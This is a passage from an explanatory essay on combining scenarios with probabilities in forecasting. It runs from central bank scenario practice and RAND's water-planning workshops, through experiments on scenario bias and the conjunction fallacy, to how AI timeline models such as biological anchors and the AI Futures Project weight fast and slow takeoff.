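With the 20% energy shock, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.2 × 0.8 × 3² = 1.44, so 59% of the variance comes from not knowing whether the shock will happen. A reader can work this out from the scenarios and the mixture together, but not from the fan alone. Dhar stops short of recommending the method to policymakers, whose problem he considers different.

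Michael Grady of Aviva Investors, who used to produce the Bank's forecast, did recommend something like it. Staff would tell the committee how probable they thought each scenario was, and the committee would choose the most likely ones and weight them together into its central projection. He also wanted to keep the fan charts. The central projection would change from a mode to something close to a mean. In the example, it would rise from 2% to 2.6%, and the Bank would have to explain that its central projection was no longer the outcome it thought most likely.

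### The Federal Reserve's two displays

Since 1995, Federal Reserve Board staff have presented alternative scenarios alongside their baseline forecast in the Tealbook, a briefing for policymakers that becomes public after about five years. The scenarios include causes but no probabilities. Since 2017, the Tealbook has also included *growth-at-risk* estimates, which use a statistical model to produce a probability distribution for future growth, including the chance of a very bad year, but don't identify causes.

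Adrian and colleagues developed a way to connect the two in their 2025 paper. A Tealbook scenario is usually a single line with no distribution around it, so they first construct a distribution using entropic tilting, which alters the baseline distribution as little as possible until it agrees with what the scenario specifies. If the baseline for growth is a bell curve centred on 2% and a recession scenario specifies average growth of −1%, the method moves the curve down by 3 points and leaves its width unchanged.

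They then look for the weights that make a mixture of all the scenarios resemble the statistical distribution as closely as possible. To measure the resemblance, they imagine a fair coin deciding which of the two distributions will produce a number. Someone who knows both curves sees the number and works out the probability that it came from each. The score is the average probability this person gives to the wrong one:

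π = ∫ f(y)·p(y) / [f(y) + p(y)] dy

Here f is the mixture of scenarios and p is the statistical distribution. π is 0.5 if the two are identical, because you can't tell from the number which one it came from, and zero if they don't overlap at all.

The researchers tried this on the Tealbooks of December 2007 and December 2018, and found that both sets of scenarios lacked a very negative case for growth. The omission mattered in 2007 because the United States was entering its worst recession since the 1930s. No recession followed in 2019, but the staff's own statistical model had given some probability to an outcome that none of their scenarios described. This supports part of Goodhart's objection. Policy institutions tend to choose scenarios that differ only modestly from the baseline, and a reader of the Tealbook could not easily have noticed this without a distribution to compare them with.

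The meaning of the weights is less clear. The 2025 paper describes them both as probabilities derived from the match and as measures of how closely each scenario agrees with the statistical distribution. Reading them as measures of agreement is safer, because a scenario with the right average growth can get a high weight even if its story is wrong. A match on growth alone would not distinguish a recession caused by a banking crisis from an equally deep one caused by an oil shock.

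### Publishing no central forecast

Goodhart had sometimes considered the more drastic step of leaving out the central line so that readers could not fixate on it. A central bank would publish an even number of scenarios, two or four, so that none was in the middle, and either state their probabilities or let readers decide how likely each was. He concluded that the "howl of rage" would make this politically impossible.

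The Bank of England kept its central projection when it adopted scenarios. Its May 2025 Monetary Policy Report presented two scenarios alongside the projection, one in which weak demand brought inflation down faster and one in which wages and prices kept it high for longer. The Bank offered both as illustrations and did not average them into the projection.

The Bank of Canada left out its base case in April 2025. The United States had been announcing, changing and suspending tariffs for weeks, and the Bank said the uncertainty made it unusually hard to project growth and inflation. Its Monetary Policy Report gave two scenarios instead. In one, tariffs stayed limited, growth weakened for a while and inflation remained around the 2% target. In the other, a long trade war put Canada into recession and pushed inflation above 3% for a time in 2026. The Bank added that many other trade policies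 were possible, so a reader couldn't produce an overall forecast just by weighting the two scenarios.

Leaving out the base case let the Bank avoid publishing a number it didn't believe, but it still had to set an interest rate, which it held at 2.75%. That decision required some view of how likely the trade war was, or at least a judgement that the same rate would suit both scenarios.

The July report again had no base case. Instead, the Bank analysed what would happen under the tariffs then in force, with alternatives for higher and lower ones. It restored the base case in October 2025, after six months without one, because it judged that the effects of the American measures had become somewhat clearer. It warned that the risks around the projection were still wider than usual. A forecaster can reasonably withhold a central estimate for two quarters while another government decides its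 tariffs, but someone planning a sea wall would have to wait decades for the dispute over ice cliffs to be settled.

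## How readers use scenarios with and without probabilities

Goodhart and Julius could only guess how the public would respond to a central bank's scenarios. More than fifteen years earlier, RAND researchers had watched people use scenarios for a real decision. They showed managers of a California water agency the same climate uncertainty in three ways: as plain scenarios, as results weighted by probability, and as scenarios chosen because the agency's plan failed in them.

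### One agency, three presentations

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency served about 800,000 people in Southern California and expected up to 300,000 more by 2025. Its 2005 plan relied on raising groundwater use by 75% and recycling more than six times as much wastewater. The agency had not yet examined how well the plan would work in a changing climate.

*Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the workshops. *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008), by a member of the team, summarises the results. The participants were the agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and other community members. During the sessions, they answered surveys about what they had understood, whether they would change their policies and what they thought of the methods.

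The plain version had four scenarios. The climate became either slightly warmer and wetter or hotter and drier, and the agency either met its goals for recycling and groundwater or missed them. In the wetter climate, the plan had no bad years. In the drier one, 19% of years were bad if the agency met its goals and 42% if it missed them. A manager could see that meeting the goals mattered if the climate became drier, but not how likely a drier climate was.

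For the probability-weighted version, climate scientists combined 21 models, giving more weight to those that reproduced the past climate well and agreed with the others. The likely change in winter precipitation between 2000 and 2030 ranged from a 19% fall to an 8% rise. RAND also asked the agency's planners and local people how likely the agency was to meet its goals. Averaging over whether it meets them would hide from the managers, as it would from climate negotiators, how much they could gain by trying harder.

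### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

The remaining version used *robust decision making*, which Lempert and colleagues had proposed for deep uncertainty. Analysts using this method start with a plan and look for the conditions that would make it fail, whereas in a conventional analysis they start with the probabilities of future conditions and calculate which plan does best on average.

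RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how researchers built a computer model of the region's water supply and ran the agency's plan through 200 futures, all with falling precipitation. The futures differed in the climate, the cost of imported water, how much rain soaked through to the groundwater, and whether the agency's projects finished on time. They counted the plan as failing if supplying water and covering shortages cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years, about 20% above the cost if all the agency's assumptions held. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

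The researchers then ran a statistical search for what the expensive futures had in common. The plan was likely to fail when precipitation fell sharply, climate change greatly reduced imports and less water soaked into the ground, all at once. According to Lempert, these three conditions explain 70% of the failures. Together they form a scenario that the researchers found by testing the plan rather than choosing it in advance.

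The researchers also tested eight alternatives. If the agency kept its plan but monitored its reserves and took further action when they ran low, failures dropped from about 120 to 30. If it made every improvement under consideration, there were almost no failures.

These counts are easy to mistake for probabilities. A plan that fails in 120 of 200 futures does not have a 60% chance of failing, because the researchers left out the futures with more rain and spread the rest across the plausible combinations of conditions, regardless of how likely each combination was. A manager who read the count as a probability would probably not notice that this weights the futures equally, as Wigley and Raper did with the SRES scenarios.

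### The break-even probability

Once an analyst knows which conditions would make a plan fail, it helps to work out how likely those conditions would have to be to justify changing the plan. The table gives the total costs of three plans in billions of dollars. The figures in the top row come from two of the futures that Lempert presented, one benign and one adverse. The other figures are invented.

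| Plan | Benign conditions | Adverse conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current plan throughout | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Keep it, but add measures if reserves run low | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Add all the measures now | 3.5 | 3.9 |

Let p be the probability of adverse conditions. Keeping the current plan has an expected cost of 3.3 + 2.0p, and acting now has an expected cost of 3.5 + 0.4p. The two are equal when

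3.3 + 2.0p = 3.5 + 0.4p, so p = 0.2/1.6 = 12.5%

This is the *break-even probability*. Above 12.5%, acting now is cheaper on average than never changing the plan. The managers only need to agree on whether p is above or below 12.5%, which is much easier than agreeing on p itself if their estimates run from 20% to 60%.

However, the break-even probability depends on the alternatives. Watching the reserves and acting later costs 3.3 + 0.9p, so acting now is better only if p exceeds 40%. Managers whose estimates of p run from 20% to 60% agree that the agency should change its current plan, but whether it should act now or wait depends on which estimate is right. If their estimates ran only from 5% to 30%, they could all agree to wait without settling the value of p.

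The agency's actual decision was easier than this. RAND reports that local measures such as using water more efficiently would be cheaper than future imports, so acting early would save money however the climate changed. The main argument for delay was that acting early would take staff time and political goodwill. The agency decided to invest more in efficiency soon and to monitor the rest of the plan.

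### What the participants preferred

Participants strongly agreed that the plan-failure scenarios gave results they could use in planning, but only somewhat agreed that the plain scenarios did. They somewhat agreed that each kind helped them see how to improve the plan. They strongly disagreed that the plan-failure scenarios were easy to explain to decision-makers, but somewhat agreed that the plain ones were.

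Lempert only summarizes these ratings in words, and he doesn't give the number of raters or any ratings for the probability-weighted version. His summaries support designing scenarios around a decision, although this makes the scenarios somewhat less clear. They don't show whether the managers would have done better with or without probabilities.

A fourth workshop presented the plan-failure analysis in several formats. Afterwards, 35% of participants thought the consequences of bad climate change were more serious than they had previously believed, and 40% thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely. Three-quarters had more confidence in the planners' ability to cope.

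The 40% figure has two possible explanations. Participants may have learned that their plan was more fragile than they had assumed, which would be a good reason to raise the probability of a bad outcome. Or picturing shortages in detail may have made them seem more likely. Maven's Notebook's *Considering the role of individual cognition when using scenarios* (2023) covers a talk by Parker, who said that concrete scenarios can draw attention to unlikely but serious outcomes that decision-makers tend to neglect, but can also lead them to overestimate how likely those outcomes are. Parker also thought that presenting an unwelcome future as a possibility instead of a prediction might make it less threatening, and so easier to plan for.

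### When scenarios make forecasts worse

People can find scenarios helpful and still forecast less well with them. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested this on 68 business students in a forecasting course at Bilkent University in Turkey.

Each student saw graphs of the past 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets. The researchers had generated the figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, with a standard deviation of 12.5 units for three products and 25 for the others. The best forecast for the next week was therefore 125 units for every product. The students forecast demand for each product, gave the probability that the actual figure would fall within 5% of their forecast, and divided a production capacity of 750 units among the six.

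One group saw only the graphs. Another also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product. For one phone, the optimistic scenario mentioned good reviews and a possible small rise in demand, while the pessimistic one described a dispute with a supplier. The third group read similar scenarios in much stronger language.

| Group | Students | Average forecast error (units) | Expected sales from production plan (units) |
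|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 23 | 16.9 | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 23 | 24.3 | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 22 | 23.4 | 643 |

Students' errors were about 40% larger with scenarios. The gap between students with no scenarios and those with mild ones was about one standard deviation across individual students, a large effect. Differences like those among the three groups would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.004). A commercial forecasting program using the same 20 weeks of data had an average error of 10.7 units.

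Students who were given scenarios also made worse production plans. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with the program's and adjusted the plans to use full capacity, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the worse forecasts had caused the worse decisions.

The students had read one story pointing to higher demand and another pointing to lower demand, but the two didn't cancel out. The students seem to have believed whichever story matched the latest movement and discounted the other. People who extend a graph by eye already give too much weight to the latest point, and Goodwin and colleagues found that scenarios increased this tendency. In the less noisy series, when demand in the last week was 20 units above average, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 21 units, while those with scenarios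 raised them by about 30.

The students appear to have supplied their own weights, as Schneider would have expected, and those weights depended on random noise.

Scenarios also did not make the students less confident, although they are often used for that purpose. The researchers used each student's stated confidence to calculate how much variation that student expected. For example, a student who forecasts 140 units and is 80% sure of being within 5% expects a standard deviation of about 5.5 units. Of the 408 estimates, 402 were too low. For the noisier products, the average implied standard deviation was between 5 and 6.5 units in every group, but the true figure was 25.

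The strength of the wording made no significant difference to any of this. That is weak evidence against Bernanke's view that central bankers could convey the likelihood of a risk in words, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups of 22 and 23. The students who had read scenarios still rated them 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness in making forecasts. The favourable ratings from the water agency should therefore be treated with caution, because they also measured people's opinions of a method rather than the quality of their decisions.

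The experiment is a limited guide to long-range forecasting. Demand stayed at 125 whatever the stories described, so the scenarios contained no useful information and could only distract, whereas a real manager would want to know about a dispute with a supplier. Participants also had to forecast just one week ahead from a graph, and planners thinking about 2100 have no graph nearly as informative. No group received scenarios with probabilities, so the experiment didn't test whether stating a 10% probability beside the supplier story would have prevented the harm.

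Earlier studies that Goodwin and colleagues review gave mixed results. Schnaars and Topol (1987) gave forecasters optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios, and the forecasters became more confident without becoming more accurate. Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) found that people predicting how long a task would take focused on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones. Some researchers have reduced overconfidence by asking people to write their own scenarios, which people find more plausible than ones they are given.

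Published probabilities don't guarantee better reading either, as the regional assessments that misread the IPCC's likely range for sea level showed.

### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

A scenario usually strings several events together, and each added event can only lower the probability of the whole. If A and B are two events,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every future in which both happen is also one in which A happens. People often judge the combination more likely anyway, an error known as the *conjunction fallacy*.

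In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had been deeply concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

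Critics reply that some people take "bank teller" to mean a teller who is not a feminist, which may make their answer sensible. Another of the paper's experiments avoids that problem and is closer to scenario writing. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that it and the United States would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Each person saw only one question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the average estimate for the more detailed story was more than three times as high.

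The invasion of Poland gave a reason for the suspension of relations. An analyst who had never considered an invasion might be right to raise the probability of a suspension after reading about one. But the probability of a suspension from any cause should then be at least as high as the probability of one caused by an invasion. Readers make the mistake when they raise their estimate for the detailed scenario without also raising it for the general outcome.

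A long scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. A scenario with ten steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full. This applies to any long scenario, including *AI 2027*, a detailed story of fast takeoff. The general outcome may be far more probable than the story, because many other routes could lead to it.

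It also complicates the break-even test for the water agency, whose plan was likely to fail when three conditions held together. If each has a 40% chance and they are independent, the probability of all three is 6.4%. But a drier climate could plausibly reduce both imports and percolation, the water that soaks into the ground. If imports fall in 80% of the cases in which precipitation falls sharply, and percolation falls in 75% of the cases in which both happen, the combined probability is 24%. The 12.5% break-even lies between these two figures, so the managers would have to think about how the conditions are connected, and a vivid description of a drought doesn't help them do that.

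### Probabilities that add up to more than one

In exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists to think through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. As they imagined how each future could come about, they raised its probability without lowering the others enough, so the probabilities added up to more than 100% even though only one of the futures could happen. The effect was stronger among experts who drew on many different ideas than among those committed to a single big one, although the first group generally made better predictions.

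Suppose an expert gives three rival futures probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%. After working through detailed stories for the two less likely ones, the expert raises them to 45% and 35% but leaves the most likely one at 60%. The probabilities now add up to 140%, so each must be divided by 1.4 to bring the total back to 100%. This gives 43%, 32% and 25%. The most likely future has lost 17 points, although the expert found no reason to doubt it.

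A forecaster who weights scenarios into one estimate needs the weights to add up to 100%, and will notice if they don't. Rescaling them won't recover the expert's original judgement, but it makes the forecaster reconsider them. Publishing scenarios separately, without probabilities, provides no such check. Readers who find each scenario convincing in turn may never notice that the probabilities they would assign add up to, say, 140%. This is a good reason to at least ask for weights, ideally both before and after the scenarios are written, whether or not the forecaster publishes them.

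### Joining scenarios to forecasting questions

Despite these results, Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic proposed in "A Better Crystal Ball" that planners combine scenarios with probabilistic forecasting. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) replied to critics of the idea. They wrote that scenario planners think there are too many possible futures to judge by anything but plausibility, whereas forecasters think they can calculate the odds.

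To combine scenarios with probability forecasts, planners write scenarios for the distant future and then look for short-range questions whose answers would show which scenario the world is moving towards. Forecasters estimate the probability of each answer and revise their estimates as news arrives.

The economist with a 15% probability of transformed production could use this method. Suppose productivity growth has a 50% chance of exceeding 3% within three years if the transformation is coming, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Its overall chance of exceeding 3% is then

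0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 16%

If productivity growth exceeds 3%, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the transformation from 15% to about 47%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 9%. If a group of good forecasters gave growth above 3% a 30% chance and accepted the 50% and 10% figures, they would imply a 50% chance of the transformation, even if none of them had been willing to state a probability for it.

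The journal *Foresight* published six commentaries on the proposal, including one by Paul Goodwin, lead author on the experiment with students, and Batchelor's (2021) *Scenarios with Probabilities for Financial Forecasting*. Several commentators doubted that the combination could work under deep uncertainty, relying on Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty.

In the example, the doubt applies to the 50% and 10%. Readers can check a forecast of productivity growth after three years, but not how likely that growth was to follow from a transformation that has never happened. A sceptic who thought fast growth had only a 20% chance even if the transformation was coming would raise the transformation's probability to just 26% after seeing fast growth. The sceptic would still disagree widely with someone who had seen the same growth but accepted the 50%.

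The critics are therefore right that short-range questions do not turn deep uncertainty into measurable risk. But Tetlock and Scoblic's method can still be worthwhile, because both sides must say in advance what they would count as evidence, and both would revise in the same direction. Its usefulness depends more on whether rival scenarios differ early enough. With low emissions, the ice-cliff model and the standard models barely differ even for 2100, so forecasters could not distinguish them by asking about sea level in 2035. They would have to ask about something closer to the disputed mechanism, such as whether a particular ice shelf will have broken up by then and how the cliff behind it will have behaved.

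## AI timeline models: fast takeoff weighted into the forecast

A fast takeoff and a slow one might also look similar until AI systems are doing most AI research. Forecasters of advanced AI have still put probabilities on both, usually inside a computer model that produces a single distribution of dates.

### Biological anchors

The best-known early model comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimates when *transformative AI*, meaning AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution, will arrive. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody could afford that much.

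Nobody had trained one, so she used biology as a guide. On her central estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, or roughly 10²⁴ by adulthood. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and repeating evolution would take about 10⁴¹ operations. She also made estimates based on how artificial neural networks learn, which fell between these extremes. She weighted these "anchors" much as seismologists weight the branches of a logic tree.

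| Anchor | Assumption about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
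| Long-horizon network | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting weeks to years | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems performed over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than the anchors suggest | 10% |

Each anchor was a distribution covering several powers of ten, and Cotra combined them into a weighted mixture. She then forecast how quickly computation would get cheaper, how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and how much the largest project would spend. The probability of transformative AI by a given year was the share of the mixture that fell within what such a project could afford by then.

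Cotra's distribution has a median of about 2050 but no mean, because the 10% on "none of these" has no date attached. About a quarter of the weight is on the two least demanding anchors, and about a third is on the long-horizon and evolution anchors and "none of these", so the median falls among the medium-horizon and genome anchors.

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can score the forecast yet, but by 2022 Cotra had moved her own median from 2050 to 2040. She now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying in November 2026 that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". That isn't a median forecast, but the date it implies is much earlier than 2050.

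The report also left out the mechanism behind fast takeoff. In Cotra's model, human researchers set the pace at which algorithms improve, and AI systems do nothing to speed it up. Tom Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model kept her method for estimating the training requirement but divided AI research into many tasks, which AI systems gradually take over. With Davidson's original settings, it predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computation and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the same model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

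### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its model forecasts when AI will automate AI research and how fast AI will improve afterwards.

The model starts with METR's estimates of how long a coding task each new AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. It extends this trend until it reaches an *automated coder*, which could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. It adjusts the trend for limits on the growth of computing power and for the help that AI already gives researchers.

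An automated coder can carry out experiments faster but may still be poor at choosing them. The next stage therefore covers *research taste*, which includes setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary.

In the last stage, AI systems improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence. The main milestone is superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines as an AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

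Whether that last stage takes months or decades depends mainly on a feedback loop. Better research taste produces more progress from each experiment, and the progress improves taste further. But good ideas also become harder to find. The authors measure progress by AI's *uplift* to research, meaning the factor by which AI speeds it up, and ask how long each doubling of uplift takes compared with the one before. If that ratio is b and the first doubling takes time T, then n doublings take

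T × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b)

provided b isn't exactly 1, in which case they take nT. The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, would take if the first took six months.

| Ratio of each doubling time to the last (b) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 years |
| 0.9 | 3.3 years |
| 1.0 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 13 years |

If b is 0.7, an unlimited number of doublings would in theory fit into 20 months, but if b is 1.2, the loop fizzles out and reaching superintelligence depends on building more computers.

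With every parameter set to its median, b was about 1.2. But 38% of the simulations had a b below 1, and 17% had one below 0.7. These values reflect only improvements in taste. The model also includes growing computing power and better coding, so its takeoffs are faster than the table suggests.

### How simulation does the weighting

The forecasters give this model a distribution for each uncertain parameter, such as how much more valuable a top researcher's experiments are than a median researcher's, or how quickly AI systems gain taste. The computer draws a value for each parameter, runs the model to get a set of dates, and repeats this many times. The forecast combines all the runs, whether takeoff is fast or slow. The share of runs with a fast takeoff serves as w in the mixture formula, so the forecasters don't enter a probability of fast takeoff themselves.

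This has an advantage over asking experts for w directly, because a sceptic can look for the assumption behind it. Readers can change the parameters on the project's website and see how the dates change.

It also allows the probability of fast takeoff to vary with the date. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder (a more demanding version of the automated coder) in 2027, 35% have a b lower than in the group's earlier model, about twice the share among all simulations. A reader who applied the overall odds of a fast takeoff to an early date would understate the model's odds. One reason is that some parameter values strengthen the effect of automation both before and after that milestone. Kokotajlo isn't sure the connection is real. He suspects that if automation comes late, takeoff could be extremely fast, because so much computing power will have accumulated by then.

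### Why the median run can mislead

The website also shows a single trajectory with every parameter set to its median. This is easy to confuse with the median of the simulations, but the two can differ a lot.

Suppose a model predicts an automated coder in 2030, but three possible obstacles would each add ten years if real. Each obstacle has an independent 30% chance of being real. Each is absent at its median setting, so the run with median parameters gives 2030. But about 66% of simulations contain at least one obstacle, and the median simulation gives 2040.

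In more than a third of the AI Futures Model's simulations, taste alone sustains a loop in which each doubling comes faster than the last. The run with median parameters has no such loop, and taste alone gives slower and slower doublings. A reader who looks only at that run misses the fast case, even though the full set of simulations gives it weight.

Confusion over these summaries reached the newspapers in early 2026. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared an old mode with a new run using median parameters. The authors' medians had already been later than that mode. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved from 2028 to December 2030, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from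 2031 to January 2035. Both delays are substantial, but the authors had never been confident of 2027. They admit they hadn't displayed their old medians or new modes very prominently.

### Adjusting for what the model leaves out

Each author adjusts the model's output by judgement to allow for things the model omits, and calls the resulting personal forecast "all-things-considered". The table shows Lifland's adjustments in December 2025.

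| Forecast | Model with Lifland's parameters | After his adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, median | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Automated coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Automated coder to superintelligence in under one year | 26% | 30% |
| Automated coder to superintelligence in under three years | 43% | 60% |

He moved his forecast for the automated coder later, mainly because models contain unknown mistakes. The group's earlier model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he had moved his own median later, to 2030, and by December 2025 he was glad he had. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress more than the model assumed.

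For takeoff, he adjusted the model's forecast in the opposite direction. The model leaves out AI systems that design and manufacture better chips or automate the wider economy. These advances take longer to have an effect than better software does, so they matter most to takeoffs of more than a few months. He therefore raised the chance of a takeoff lasting between one and three years from 17% to 30%, but the chance of one lasting under a year by only four percentage points.

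The change moves the median gap between an automated coder and superintelligence from more than three years, with the model's figures, to less than three, with Lifland's. The two kinds of adjustment also work in opposite directions. In January, his median for the automated coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, but his median for AI that matches top experts was about a year and a half earlier. Somebody who saw only the second median would not know that he thought the model's date for automated coding was too early and its progress after that too slow.

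Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster at the project, set explicit rules for takeoff in August 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, he gave each simulation a maximum time between an automated coder and AI that matches top experts, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and no limit. This halves the share of simulations in which the gap exceeds five years. To allow for unknown delays, he also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, which removes a quarter of the takeoffs shorter than that.

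Halstead's numbers are no better founded than Lifland's, since no data determine whether the shortest limit should be two years or three. But readers can rerun Halstead's calculation with different limits, which they can't do with Lifland's increase from 43% to 60% because it rests on a general feeling.

### Three ways to date the automated coder

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. By August the forecasters had become unhappy with relying on METR's time horizons. Nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does.

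Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' programmers. They ran the model separately with each method and took a weighted mixture of the results.

Their simplest version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI had doubled programmers' speed (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19:

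log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

From August 2026, that gives about May 2028. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, which the full model suggests, adds less than four months, so not knowing the exact threshold matters little. The doubling time and uplift matter more. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the date becomes about November 2027. If uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that METR considered biased downwards, the date becomes about May 2029.

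All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Because the dates were so close, the weights hardly affected the combined median. The agreement is only weak support, though, because the same people chose the parameters for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

The August version also accounts for the time needed to train a new AI system before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm. This change made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and reduced the chance of a very fast one.

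### The November revision

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

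If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its former rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared this speedup with their August forecasts. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

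They responded partly by filtering, keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate. This works like Bayes' rule and can change the odds of fast takeoff a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8% of the simulations with ever-faster doublings reach an acceleration of 1.7 by November, but only 1% of the others do. Filtering would then raise the share of simulations with ever-faster doublings from 38% to 83%.

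The filtered model gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. When the forecasters also required the simulations to match a smaller acceleration of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. Simple extrapolations of other trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
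| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. This range spans 50%, so some of their median dates fall before the end of 2027 and others fall after it.

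Filtering assumes that the model's structure is right and only its parameter values were in doubt. If fewer than 4% of runs match what happened, the new forecast depends on unusual combinations of parameters that nobody had examined closely. The low match rate may instead mean that the model's structure is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason the model had missed the acceleration but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

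The evidence is also hard for outsiders to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR wouldn't be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If 80% of the acceleration is attributed to AI, AI's contribution is between about 1.2 and 2.6 times, and the bottom of that range would have been much less improbable under the model. Mother Jones reports that one sceptic of an intelligence explosion thought the published report "is missing too much".

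In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline scenario instead of one possibility. A published median can encourage this, because raising the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from 45% to 55% moves the median to before 2028.

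### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Since August, all these forecasts have been conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. They do not account for the chance that governments or companies deliberately slow it down. The forecasters say they hadn't been clear about this before. Their supplementary material implied that they allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of them were assuming there would be none.

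So the "all-things-considered" forecast is now conditional on no deliberate slowdown, though it does account for errors in the model, data shortages and chip factories. Suppose a business accepts a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown strict enough to prevent it. Its overall probability should be 0.7 × 60% = 42%.

A slowdown is plausible. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. A business planning for 2027 needs to estimate how that disagreement will end.

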